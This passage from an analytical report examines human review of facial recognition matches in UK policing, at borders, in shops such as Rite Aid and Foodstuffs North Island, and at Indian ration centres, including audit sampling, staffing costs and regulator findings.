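This gives eight posts, which need 47 full-time equivalent staff to cover around the clock. If each of the 43 forces in England and Wales kept just one reviewer on duty at all times, they would need 251 between them. The difference in cost is about £12 million a year. It would be smaller in practice, because most requests can wait until the morning and a small force does not need a night reviewer. But a shared bureau may be the only affordable way to reach a specialist for an urgent case at 2am.

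The Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents large American police forces, gave similar advice in 2021. It recommended giving access only to people trained in facial identification who are not involved in the investigation, if possible, and having a second examiner confirm each initial finding. It also advised agencies new to the technology to work with others that already have responsible programmes. A central reviewer is less likely to know the suspect's record or the investigator's theory, either of which can bias a comparison.

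Police Scotland already has a central bureau for the Police National Database. Under the NYPD patrol guide, investigators must send images to the Facial Identification Section with a case or complaint number. The section also helps other agencies, including some in New Jersey, and often works on non-criminal cases such as identifying people who have died. But the department sets no timeframe for these outside requests, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Process for agencies to request facial recognition assistance from NYPD* (2025). A small agency that depends on a larger one may therefore wait behind the larger agency's own cases. It could avoid this by paying for a share of the bureau and agreeing on a maximum waiting time.

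Sharing equipment is simpler than sharing reviewers. Statewatch reported that Bedfordshire Police lent its live facial recognition vans to Cambridgeshire for use in Peterborough, and the Leapwise analysis called for national coordination of live deployments. The planned national system could give every force the same software while leaving each to find its own reviewers. Forces would then have a better algorithm, but a small force would still need to staff review work amounting to a ninth of a full-time job.

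If a bureau makes a mistake, several forces may treat its answer as authoritative, much as three Maryland police departments relied on one bank investigator in the case of Kimberlee Williams. Forces that use a bureau also still need to train their investigators, who have to choose suitable images and corroborate the result.

Officers can also bypass a central unit. The NYPD had one, and a rule that investigators should use it, but one investigator got a New York City Fire Department official to run a Clearview AI search involving a pro-Palestinian demonstrator. A judge later found that this clearly broke the police department's policy.

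## Who checks the reviewers

A police force can check a reviewer's decision while the case is still open, or audit a sample of past searches. Outside bodies can check whether the force does either.

| Who checks | What they are best placed to find | Records they need | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor, before anyone acts on a match | A wrong match in time to prevent an arrest | Both images, the reviewer's reasons and the case file | Habits that show up only across many cases |
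| An internal auditor, who samples past searches | Habits, such as never rejecting a match or searching with blurred images | Every search, including those without a match, and what happened afterwards | Rare errors |
| An outside regulator, inspectorate or commissioner | Missing policies, missing auditors and problems that senior officers have left alone | Policies, training records, audit results and access to the files | Most errors in individual cases |

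A supervisor could notice that a facial recognition match is the wrong height if the case file includes a description of the suspect. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after using facial recognition to investigate a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says the man they wanted was 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. A reviewer who sees only two faces cannot notice that eight-inch difference, and neither can an auditor who later reads only the search record.

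Auditors are more likely than supervisors to notice poor working habits. Auditors found the blurred and crowded images that British users had uploaded, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). A supervisor might excuse one blurred image in an urgent case, but an auditor who finds 20 can ask whether they came from the same team.

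Supervisors also need checking. Between October 2023 and October 2025, the New York police logged 98 approved requests for searches of image databases outside the department, all sent to the border agency. Biometric Update reported that the city's watchdog found no refusals in the records and little explanation for the approvals. Outsiders can't tell from the log whether the requests were justified.

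### The audit returns from 43 forces

In its November 2026 inspection report, HMICFRS cited the National Police Chiefs' Council's returns for the 1% audit that every force in England and Wales must carry out. The figures LBC reported together account for all 43 forces.

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
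| Had an auditor who could not access the Police National Database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 forces, or 28%, showed that they had met the requirement. Some of the 22 may have done the audit but neglected the form. If all 22 had done the audit, 34 forces would have complied.

The ten forces that audited more than 1% may still have reviewed few records. A force with 950 searches a year would exceed the 1% requirement by auditing ten. The two auditors without database access presumably had to ask colleagues for the records, which could let the people under audit influence what the auditors saw.

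The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* reports tests of the database's biased algorithm and says that policing was "confident" that existing training, processes and practices protected the public. The audit returns give little support for that confidence, since most forces could not show they had checked whether staff followed those practices.

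Chief constable Amanda Blakeman responded that the council was helping forces strengthen oversight and performance monitoring. Staff shortages are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a 1% audit would take the average force only about five days a year. HMICFRS wants officials to review the audit requirements by 30 June 2027.

### What a 1% sample can find

In a force with 25,000 searches a year, a 1% sample covers 250. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirmed ten matches that year. If the auditor picks $n$ of $N$ records at random and $K$ of them contain an error, the chance that the sample includes at least one error is

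$$1-\frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}\approx 1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^K$$

For 250 records and ten errors, the chance is 9.6%. The audit would miss all ten errors nine times out of ten.

| Share audited | Records | Chance of including at least one of the ten errors | Time at half an hour per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 | 10% | 125 hours |
| 5% | 1,250 | 40% | 625 hours |
| 10% | 2,500 | 65% | 1,250 hours |
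| 26% | 6,500 | 95% | 3,250 hours |

Auditing 26% of searches would occupy more than two full-time employees. The force could do much better with the original 125 hours by sampling only confirmed matches, since all ten errors are among them. If reviewers confirm a match in 1.5% of searches, as in Police Scotland's use of the database, the force has about 375 confirmed matches, and a sample of 250 would almost certainly include at least one error. If they confirm a match in 25% of searches, as New York did in 2019, the force has 6,250 confirmed matches, and the same sample has about a one in three chance of including an error.

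The auditor would still need to check some searches that ended without a confirmed match, to find suspects whom reviewers overlooked and searches that staff should never have run.

An audit can find no errors even when a force has made many. If an auditor checks 250 randomly chosen records and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a force that ran 25,000 searches, that would be about 300 errors.

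An auditor can also miss a wrong match that is in the sample. Checking only that the officer recorded a lawful reason will not reveal it. If the auditor compares the faces, the same lookalike that fooled the reviewer may also fool the auditor. In the earlier illustration, where half of all false matches fool 40% of people and the other half fool 2%, a second person would accept 38% of the false matches that the first had accepted. At that rate, the chance that the 1% audit catches any of the ten errors falls from 9.6% to 6%.

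Forces could learn more by combining their audit results. If reviewers everywhere made errors at the same rate, there would be about 120 errors among the UK's 300,000 searches. A 1% sample of all those searches would have a 70% chance of including at least one error. If only 12 of 43 forces audited 1% of their searches, and every force made an equal share of the searches, the chance would be 29%.

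A force could also add every case in which officers stopped or arrested someone and then discovered that the match was wrong. The arrest of Alvi Choudhury, for example, would have qualified within hours. Because the error would already be known, the auditor would only need to find out how the reviewer and the investigator missed it. But investigators would have to report the outcome to whoever keeps the search records, and this method would not find errors that nobody had noticed.

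### The records an auditor needs

According to Biometric Update, the inspection found that police forces often had too little information to judge how effectively they used retrospective facial recognition. Big Brother Watch takes the inspection to mean that "police aren't even logging their use" of it, which probably overstates the problem, because the inspectorate was able to count the searches. The inspectors praised West Yorkshire Police's FaceReveal software for its case management and analysis, so a force can keep better records without waiting for the national system.

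The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometric data in Scotland, found the same gap in his 2025 review. Police Scotland did not collect or analyse data on whether its searches worked, and had no specific policy for them. His team planned to audit the reason codes that staff enter for each search, which can show whether someone had a lawful purpose but not whether the reviewer chose the right face. The commissioner also concluded that a person always verifies the results, but he could not say how accurate that check was.

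Privacy rules can remove the evidence an auditor needs. The Metropolitan Police began its pilot of facial recognition on officers' phones on 17 November 2026. Under its policy, the force keeps an audit log but deletes probe images within 31 days of completing a search, unless it has to keep them for disclosure in a legal case (Biometric Update, *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*). For most searches, an auditor who visited once a year would find a log entry but no probe image to compare.

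The auditor could draw a random sample every week and compare the faces before the force deletes the images. This would be better than keeping every image for a year, which would solve the auditor's problem but reduce the privacy of the people photographed, most of whom may have done nothing wrong.

The auditor also needs the original probe image. In New York, the watchdog found that the police department's products had editing tools that went beyond department policy, including a paintbrush. Officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively, but said current staff do not. If an investigator has painted in part of a face, a supervisor who sees only the edited version is comparing the candidate partly with the investigator's guess.

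New York City's Local Law 55 of 2025 now requires the department to keep both the original and the altered photograph, record the changes and conduct annual facial recognition audits. The watchdog recommended similar measures in 2022, but the department rejected them.

### The data protection regulator's police audits

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, began auditing police use of facial recognition in 2025. The Metropolitan Police had first deployed the technology in August 2016, and Computer Weekly asked the ICO why it had waited so long. The ICO did not answer the publication's questions about how forces keep unlawfully held custody images off their watchlists.

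By August 2026 the ICO had completed five audits, covering South Wales and Gwent together, Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* counts these as five forces, although the list names six. The audits produced 107 recommendations. Forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

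Compliance was generally better for live use than for retrospective searches. The ICO asked forces to keep clearer records of where personal information comes from and who receives it, to obtain images from appropriate sources, and to check their systems for accuracy and bias. Its wider advice includes setting up internal audit procedures, logging every use and setting standards for image quality.

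West Yorkshire was rated "reasonable" for assurance in both live and retrospective use. Greater Manchester received the same rating for live use but only "limited" assurance for retrospective use, because it had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined staff roles.

These ratings do not measure how well reviewers compare faces. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations. ICO (2025) said its audits focus on governance and the use of personal information, "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology". Whatever the ratings, Greater Manchester's reviewers could be excellent and West Yorkshire's poor. To find out, an auditor would have to test them on pairs of photographs with known answers or recheck their past decisions.

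Police forces can find problems before a regulator does. Essex Police had paused its live deployments before the ICO arrived, after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks itself, as the ICO acknowledged. Its impact assessment had recorded only one false match in 383,000 scans. That figure alone gave no reason to suspect a problem, and one error is too few to compare error rates between groups of people.

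### The Metropolitan Police audit

The ICO published a summary of its audit of the Metropolitan Police a few weeks after the government announced its planned facial recognition law. It made 11 recommendations on live facial recognition and 18 on retrospective use. Biometric Update reported that three of the 18 on retrospective use were urgent and another 11 were high priority.

The force's data protection officer, who is supposed to monitor how it handles personal information, appeared to the auditors to be "detached" from retrospective searches. The auditors could not establish that investigators followed the rules on how long to keep probe images. They also found that the force had poorly documented when staff should move from its own system to the Police National Database. The force had not listed that database separately in its register of information.

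For live use, the ICO attributed the data protection officer's limited involvement in some reviews to the newness of the role. Retrospective search is the older technology, so newness is a less convincing explanation for its greater number of problems.

The audit's overall rating was "reasonable", but it also included urgent recommendations, so a police chief who quoted only the rating could give the public too favourable an impression. The audit did not cover searches on officers' phones, which the force was still developing at the time.

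### What outside bodies can reach

An outside body may not know about a problem it should be checking. The ICO learned of the bias in the national database's algorithm about a year after police chiefs had changed the threshold in response. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told her office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

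The ICO can take enforcement action as well as give advice. According to *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026), it gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice in 2026 over privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform for reporting retail crime. That case did not concern reviewers, but the regulator says it may take further action over the biased algorithm. It is monitoring cases in which an incorrect match has harmed someone.

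The ICO audited about six forces in a little over a year, and at six a year it would need about seven years to visit all 43. A force audited in the first year could have different software and reviewers long before its next visit. The ICO hopes to reduce this problem by urging all forces to adopt its recommendations, but it would have to rely on them to do so. HMICFRS also inspected only a sample of forces.

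The Scottish commissioner has an easier task than his counterpart for England and Wales, William Webster, because Scotland has a single police force and Webster has 43 to consider. The Scottish commissioner also has broad legal powers, reports to the Scottish Parliament and can work with other bodies. For the 2025 review, he brought in Scotland's police inspectorate to assess how effective the searches were. The review made four recommendations, and the commissioner said he would monitor Police Scotland's action plan and report on its progress each year.

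Neither Police Scotland nor the Scottish commissioner received a complaint about retrospective search from April 2023 to January 2025. There were only 81 matches or leads in 2023–24, so there may have been few wrong ones to complain about. But people can't complain about a search they don't know about, and Kimberlee Williams did not find out about hers for years.

The Metropolitan Police's internal technology board, the mayor's policing office and an ethics panel oversee the force's phone pilot. Webster, the ICO and the equality regulator provide independent reviews and consultation. All six could approve the policy without anyone comparing a traveller's or suspect's photograph with the image the software returned, so adding overseers doesn't ensure that any of them checks the matches.

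An outside body could do that with a small staff. If forces confirm a match in 1.5% to 25% of the UK's 300,000 annual searches, they confirm between 4,500 and 75,000 matches a year. Rechecking one in ten, at half an hour each, would take between 225 and 3,750 hours, or at most two and a half full-time employees. At the £60,000 per employee assumed earlier, the rechecking would cost no more than £150,000 a year. The body would need skilled face comparers, lawyers and data protection specialists, and direct access to the images before forces delete them. The planned UK watchdog could be given both the staff and the access.

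National authorities in the EU will face a similar problem when the AI Act's rules on reviewers take effect in December 2027. An inspector will be able to confirm from the logs that two named people approved a match. But the inspector would have to examine how the software displays results, or watch the reviewers at work, to find out whether the second person saw the first one's answer before deciding.

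## Border posts, shops and welfare offices

Many people who review facial recognition results do it between other duties. Border officers also question travellers, and supermarket employees serve customers. In India, the childcare workers who check faces before handing out food also weigh babies and run a preschool. In all these jobs, the software determines which results the reviewer sees.

| Setting | Reviewer | Who comes to the reviewer's attention | What an error can do to a person |
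|---|---|---|---|
| Passport gate | Border officer at a desk | Travellers the gate refused | Delay them or make them miss a connection |
| Shop | Employees or security guards | Customers the software matched to a watchlist | Get them accused, searched or told to leave |
| Food ration centre | Childcare worker | Women the app failed to match | Send them home without food |

Shop staff, like police officers, need to be able to reject a match. Officers at passport gates and workers at ration centres mostly deal with people the software has failed to match, so they need to be able to let those people through.

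### Travellers the gate refuses

An automated passport gate opens if the similarity score passes the threshold and the other checks find no problem. Otherwise, the traveller goes to an officer at a desk, who has to work out why the gate stayed closed. The chip may be unreadable, the traveller may have looked away from the camera or changed since the photograph, or the passport may belong to someone else. The officer can look at the person from several angles, ask questions and examine other documents, so a traveller the gate rejects gets a fuller check than one it accepts.

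Passport gates are among the easier uses of facial recognition because travellers cooperate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* estimates that under ideal conditions the best systems may make a mistake only once in several hundred attempts. But officers see only some of those mistakes, because an impostor whom the gate accepts passes through without meeting an officer.

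Suppose 100,000 people use the gates and ten of them carry the passport of someone they resemble. If the gates wrongly refuse one genuine traveller in 200 and accept one of the ten impostors, officers see about 500 genuine travellers and nine impostors. Passport officers tested in 2014 accepted 14% of wrong photographs. At that rate, officers would let through about one of the nine. Better officers might catch that one, but they would not see the impostor the gate accepted.

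The border agency could send a random 1% of accepted travellers to an officer. This would take nearly 17 hours at a minute each, with only a one in 100 chance of including the impostor. The agency could instead raise the threshold until the gates refused another 500 genuine travellers. Checking them would take just as long at two minutes each, and the gates would probably refuse more impostors too. Random checks are more useful for measuring how often the gates are wrong than for catching impostors.

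Officers at the desk have their own incentive to be lenient, since in this example 98% of the people the gates refuse are genuine and each one holds up the queue.

### Queues under the Entry/Exit System

The EU's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, has made that pressure worse. For most non-EU visitors on short stays, it replaces passport stamps with a digital record that includes a facial image and fingerprints. The border check takes longest on the first visit because the border post has to create the record.

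In December 2025 ACI Europe, the trade association for airports, reported that border checks were taking up to 70% longer and that waits had reached three hours at peak times. It blamed a shortage of border guards, along with system outages and kiosks and gates that were not available. Airports want short queues and do not pay for the border guards, so the association had an interest in making this complaint. But a simple model shows how a moderately longer check can produce a very long queue. If travellers arrive at random at a single desk, each check takes $s$ minutes on average and the officer is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time, the average wait is about

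$$W=\frac{\rho\,s}{1-\rho}$$

When checks take one minute and the officer is busy half the time, travellers wait for about a minute. If checks take 70% longer, the officer is busy 85% of the time and the wait rises to nearly ten minutes. At a desk that was busy more than 59% of the time before the change, the queue keeps growing until fewer travellers arrive. The border post would need 70% more officers to restore the original workload per officer.

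A border post that cannot find those officers may have to drop part of the check. At the end of December 2025, Portugal suspended the system at Lisbon airport for three months and sent in members of the National Republican Guard, a police force, to help. Suspending the system openly may be safer than leaving it on and expecting officers to rush. The airport then knows which checks it has stopped making, whereas a rushed check leaves a record that looks the same as a careful one's.

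Border agencies can set a higher standard for the people who search their databases. In the UK, Home Office (2026) guidance requires officers to complete training and "demonstrate they are sufficiently skilled in facial matching" before they get direct access to the immigration database, which they can search for an unidentified face. The system labels each possible match high, medium or low. Officers must decide for themselves whether the faces match, and then confirm the decision with another officer.

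The requirement to demonstrate skill goes beyond the EU and American laws described earlier, which require training or competence but not a test. However, it applies to a small group of officers who search for unidentified people. An officer at a desk with a queue can't easily ask a colleague to confirm every decision. A border post could still test all its officers and send the hardest cases to the best of them, but it would need a second desk and someone to staff it.

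### Rite Aid's alerts

Shop staff usually have less training than border officers and no legal power to establish who someone is. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took the company to court in 2023. Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition* reported that Rite Aid disputed the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the account below.

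Rite Aid employees added people to the watchlist if the company believed they had committed or attempted a crime in a store. The company told its security staff to add as many people as possible, and the list grew to tens of thousands. Many of the pictures came from CCTV or employees' phones, and some from news stories. One supplier had warned that poor photographs were of little use. Rite Aid set a quality standard but regularly ignored it, according to the FTC.

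When the software found a possible match, it sent an alert to an employee's work phone. Most watchlist entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant approaching the customer, asking them to leave and calling the police if they refused. The training dealt mainly with how to use the website and add people to the list, and mentioned false matches briefly or not at all. An employee could therefore complete the course without learning that their most important task was to decide whether the alert was right.

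Employees followed customers around stores, searched them and accused them in front of their families. Some people had to leave without their medication. In one incident reported by CBS News, a worker stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and her mother missed work because the girl was so distraught.

Some of the errors should have been obvious to anyone who looked at the alerts together. Over five days, the system sent more than 900 alerts from more than 130 stores for a single picture. Staff in the Bronx added another photograph in May 2020, and over the next few months it produced more than 1,000 alerts, 99% in the Los Angeles area. An employee in Los Angeles saw only the alerts at one store and might reasonably have thought that the person had moved. A supervisor who could see where all the alerts came from could have removed the photograph within a day.

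Those 1,000 alerts made up nearly 5% of the chain's total for the period, which implies more than 20,000 alerts in a few months. The FTC counted thousands of false matches, but nobody can calculate what share of alerts were wrong because Rite Aid did not keep accurate records of their outcomes. Its second system let employees report bad matches, and company policy required them to do so, but Rite Aid did not make sure that they did.

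The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. If the company later uses any automated system of this kind, it must test the system, train its staff and handle complaints. It must also shut the system down if it cannot control the risk to customers.

### Foodstuffs North Island's two reviewers

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, set up its system differently, requiring two trained employees to verify each alert. It ran a trial in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024, alongside an inquiry by the country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. In June 2025 the regulator found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act, largely because of its safeguards. Its *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* lists the two-employee check among them.

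| Condition | Rite Aid | Foodstuffs North Island |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | Tens of thousands of people, with alerts across the country | A separate list for each store |
| People listed | Anyone the company believed had committed or attempted a crime in a store | People involved in seriously harmful behaviour, and no one under 18 |
| Training | Mainly how to use the website and add people | Required before staff could use the system |
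| Decision | An employee acted on an alert | Two trained employees had to agree |
| Outcomes | No accurate record | Recorded, but with gaps |

If all 25 stores had shared watchlists of similar length, staff would have had to handle about 25 times as many false alerts at the same threshold.

The results below come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* and from Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024), which summarises an evaluation by the analytics firm Scarlatti.

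| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat visits | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Alerts confirmed as matches | 1,208 |
| Alerts that led staff to approach someone | About 870 |
| Approaches to the wrong person | 9 |
| Wrong people whom staff asked to leave | 2 |

Staff confirmed 69% of the alerts, so as many as 534 may have been false. Staff therefore faced a much higher share of false alerts than police did in London or Western Australia. If all 534 were false and staff missed only the nine, they caught about 98% of the false alerts, a far higher share than the untrained volunteers caught of the hardest false matches in the 2026 experiment.

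The stores' records are too poor to support that figure. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, Sagen quotes details from the full inquiry report. The check failed in up to 13 cases, in which staff either approached someone before two people had verified the match or later found they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases, the notes left unclear whether the match was right, whether staff had approached the person, or both.

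A missing note does not mean that staff stopped the wrong customer, so Sagen goes too far in treating all 117 cases as failures of the check. But if staff did stop the wrong customer in all of them, mistaken approaches would make up about 13% of approaches instead of 1%, and the check would have caught closer to 80% of the false alerts. Foodstuffs could have narrowed the range of these estimates by requiring staff to fill in two boxes on a form.

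The regulator describes the original 90% threshold as a "likelihood of the images matching". If that were right, at least nine in ten alerts should have been correct, but staff confirmed fewer than seven in ten.

Foodstuffs raised the threshold to 92.5% during the trial after false matches harmed two people, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial*. Foodstuffs now uses 93%.

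### Te Ani Solomon's birthday

On 2 April 2024, staff at a New World supermarket in Rotorua mistook Te Ani Solomon for a woman they had banned. She showed them identification but could not persuade them, according to 1News' *Rotorua mother wrongly identified by supermarket as a thief* (2024). The supermarket apologised and called it "a genuine case of human error". In December she took her case to New Zealand's Human Rights Review Tribunal, arguing that the facial recognition technology was discriminatory, as RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reported.

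Scarlatti said the human process was responsible for all nine cases in which staff approached the wrong person. That is true in one sense, because the rules required people to stop the software's errors, but staff would have had no reason to approach Solomon as a banned customer if the software had not suggested her. Calling the case a human error also gives the company less reason to improve the pictures. Sagen reports that the inquiry found poor image quality was one of four factors behind a serious misidentification, and that the regulator said Foodstuffs should have checked for poor images before the trial began.

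Staff should have given identification more weight than another look at her face. It might not have settled the matter if the watchlist entry had no name, since a store may not know who a thief is. But then staff had no quick way to prove that she was the banned woman either. A shop could tell employees to let a customer keep shopping when they are unsure, because publicly humiliating her would be worse than losing some stock. A violent offender would be a harder case, but staff could keep watch without confronting anyone.

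### Two trained people on every shift

Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out the current rules. Two authorised employees must agree that the images are "reasonably identical" before anyone acts on a match. Their training covers inaccuracy and bias, how to check a match against CCTV footage, and what to do after a misidentification. Two employees must also check each new watchlist entry, including the quality of the picture.

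Reviewing alerts takes little time. The trial produced about 70 alerts per store over seven months, or one every three days. If two employees each spent a minute on every alert, they would have spent less than two and a half hours per store in total.

Having two trained people available is more demanding. A store that opens for 105 hours a week needs 210 hours of trained cover, or more than five full-time employees. It might train eight to allow for holidays and sickness. They can do their normal jobs between alerts, so the store does not have to hire anyone. But if the eight shared the reviews equally, each would check about 18 alerts in seven months, of which five or six would be unconfirmed. That is too little practice to become good at comparing strangers' faces, and the report does not require a test of that skill. A monthly exercise with known pairs of photographs would give them more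 practice than the alerts do.

Even when two reviewers check an alert well, a colleague can still approach the wrong customer. *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store* (Donaldson, 2026) describes how three staff in a London supermarket approached Warren Rajah and made him abandon his shopping because they wrongly believed the store's system had flagged him. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher. Foodstuffs faces a similar risk because its stores can use contracted guards to respond to an alert after two employees have confirmed it. The guard should carry both images and compare them with the customer before speaking.

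Foodstuffs deletes the customer's image at midnight on the day of the alert. It keeps a record of the alert for three years, but without the image, so an auditor cannot later check whether a confirmed match was right. The regulator expects the company to monitor how skin tone affects accuracy, and the company will have to do at least part of that work before it deletes the images.

The company argues that the technology makes stores safer. Scarlatti estimated that it reduced serious harm in the trial stores by 16%, or around 100 incidents, with half of the reduction coming from staff approaching repeat offenders. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* had questioned an earlier estimate of 130 incidents, noting that the group had reported only 130 cases of assault or abuse across all 320 of its stores in an earlier six-month period. The final estimate implies that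 the 25 trial stores would otherwise have had more than 600 serious incidents. The figures do not necessarily conflict, because Scarlatti's category also includes disorderly conduct and the trial stores may have recorded incidents more thoroughly. But they make it hard to compare the benefit with the number of customers wrongly approached.

### Food rations in India

India's anganwadi workers, who run local childcare centres, give take-home rations to pregnant women, breastfeeding mothers and the families of very young children. They record their work on a government phone app called the Poshan Tracker. From July 2025, the Ministry of Women and Child Development required them to verify faces through the app before giving out the rations.

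The worker first registers the woman with her Aadhaar number (India's national identity number) and a one-time password sent to the phone linked to it. The app also stores a picture of her face. When she comes for food, the worker takes a new picture and the app compares it one-to-one with the stored picture.

The government argues that the check ensures food reaches the people registered for it. A paper register cannot show this, because someone could sign for a woman who has moved away and sell her ration. A face match is harder to fake than a signature, and it gives the ministry a record of each delivery that does not depend entirely on the worker's word.

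Anganwadi workers and their unions objected that many phones were old, many villages had poor connections, and the checks added to an already heavy workload. They also said that passwords sometimes went to a phone that a husband had taken to work. Unions have an interest in emphasising such problems. Most of these problems could stop a verification before the software had compared any faces, so training the worker to compare faces would not help with them.

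An anganwadi worker does not need much of that training either. She often knows the women who come to her centre, and people recognise familiar faces far better than strangers' faces. She may therefore be certain that the software is wrong, whereas a passport officer may have to guess. She needs permission to hand over the food without a match, and an assurance that she will not get into trouble for doing so.

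Trying again helps only some women. Suppose the app never matches 4% of women because their stored pictures are too poor, and fails to match the rest 6% of the time because of bad light or a shaky hand. Nearly 10% of women will fail on the first attempt. After three attempts, almost all the women still failing are in the 4%, and they will fail again next month unless the worker replaces their stored pictures, which may require another password and a working connection.

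Repeated attempts also take time. At three minutes each, 50 verifications take two and a half hours. If a slow connection makes each one take ten minutes, all 50 take more than eight hours, and someone still has to look after the children during that time.

### The power to override a refusal

To be meaningful, review at a ration centre must allow the worker to reverse a wrongful refusal. This conflicts with the purpose of the system, which the ministry introduced partly to avoid relying on the worker's word. A dishonest worker who can override any refusal without explanation can claim rations for women who never came, but if workers can't override refusals at all, some women who are entitled to food will go without.

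Whether an override is worth the risk depends on who gets refused. If $p$ is the chance that a refused person is entitled to the food, $L_r$ is the harm of refusing her and $L_f$ is the harm of giving a ration to the wrong person, the worker should hand over the food when

$$p\,L_r>(1-p)\,L_f$$

Suppose 1,000 people claim rations and 20 of the claims are false. The app refuses 19 of the false claims and, by mistake, 5% of the 980 genuine ones. That makes 68 refusals, of which 49 are mistakes, so $p$ is 72%. Refusing all 68 would be the better policy only if giving a ration to someone with a false claim did at least 2.6 times as much harm as withholding one from someone entitled to it. That is hard to believe when the person entitled to it may be pregnant or feeding a baby. If the app became much more accurate or fraud much more common, refusing them all could become the better policy.

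The ministry could allow overrides and check for fraud afterwards. The worker would hand over the food, choose a reason from a short list and, if possible, get a signature from someone else at the centre. A supervisor would later visit a random 10% of the people whose claims were overridden to ask whether they had received their rations. If a worker entered five false overrides a month, the chance that the supervisor's sample included at least one would be 41% in the first month and 96% within six months. In the example above, the supervisor would make only about seven visits for every 1,000 claims.

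The supervisor should also look at centres with no overrides. They may have good phones and good pictures, or their workers may be sending women away. A count of successful verifications cannot show which is happening, so the app would have to record every failed attempt and whether the person left with food.

The override also has to work without a signal. If the worker needs a connection to record it, she cannot use it on the days when verification is most likely to fail. A paper form kept at the centre would be enough if the ministry accepted it.

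## Whether more staff and money would make review adequate

A few dozen people could give every retrospective search in the UK a ten-minute review, so cost alone is a weak reason not to do it. Whether the spending would work is less certain. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a commentator who thinks it "stunningly easy to build protocols around face recognition" that remove most of the risk of discrimination, for instance by requiring one more confirmation of each match. The federation doubts this. The case for investing in review has four premises:

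- Skill: trained people can catch enough of the algorithm's errors.
- Staffing: organisations can recruit these people and keep them.
- Independence: reviewers form their own judgement under pressure, and colleagues respect it.
- Correction: when review fails, someone notices and fixes the cause.

A weakness in one premise limits what the others can achieve. If skilled reviewers see a share $c$ of the false matches, reject a share $d$ of those, and colleagues respect a share $h$ of the rejections, review stops a share

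$$c\,d\,h$$

of all false matches. If each share is 90%, review stops 73%. Raising the reviewers' detection rate to 99% and changing nothing else would bring the total only to 80%. Correction determines whether anyone finds out that one of the three is too low.

### Can trained people catch enough errors?

Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these call for. One of his objections, drawn from Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation, is that an organisation adopts software because it does a task better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists adds that people and software tend to fail on the same difficult cases. People are also worse at recognising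 faces of other races, so a mostly white team could be weakest on the faces for which many algorithms produce the most false matches.

But review can be adequate even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the software, as long as the reviewer rejects many of its false matches without losing too many true ones. The untrained volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues rejected 79% of the hardest false matches, and the researchers think trained examiners would probably do better. Much of Green's evidence also comes from other tasks, such as judges overruling a score that predicts the risk of releasing a defendant. A judge has to weigh that risk against other considerations, whereas a facial recognition reviewer has to answer a factual question about whether two photographs show the same person.

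Whether reviewers' error rate is low enough depends on the number of searches. Roughly 220,000 UK searches a year return at least one possible match. If reviewers wrongly accepted a face in 1% of them, investigators would receive about 2,200 wrong names. Facial examiners in the passport experiment got about 30% of lists wrong, although some of those errors were missed matches rather than wrong acceptances, and everyday lists may be easier. Peterson and colleagues list the combined effect of human and algorithm error as an unanswered question about police use of facial recognition.

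Selected reviewers working from clear images could therefore stop most false matches, but investigators would still need corroboration to catch the rest. Spending more on reviewers will not help when an image shows too little of the face.

### Can organisations find and keep them?

Good reviewers are uncommon, short courses do not produce more of them, and their number could fall. Green cites research showing that people can lose skills when software takes over part of their work, and Peterson and colleagues ask whether facial recognition might weaken other investigative skills. A recruit who sees only the software's shortlists may never get the practice that the Metropolitan Police's super-recognisers had.

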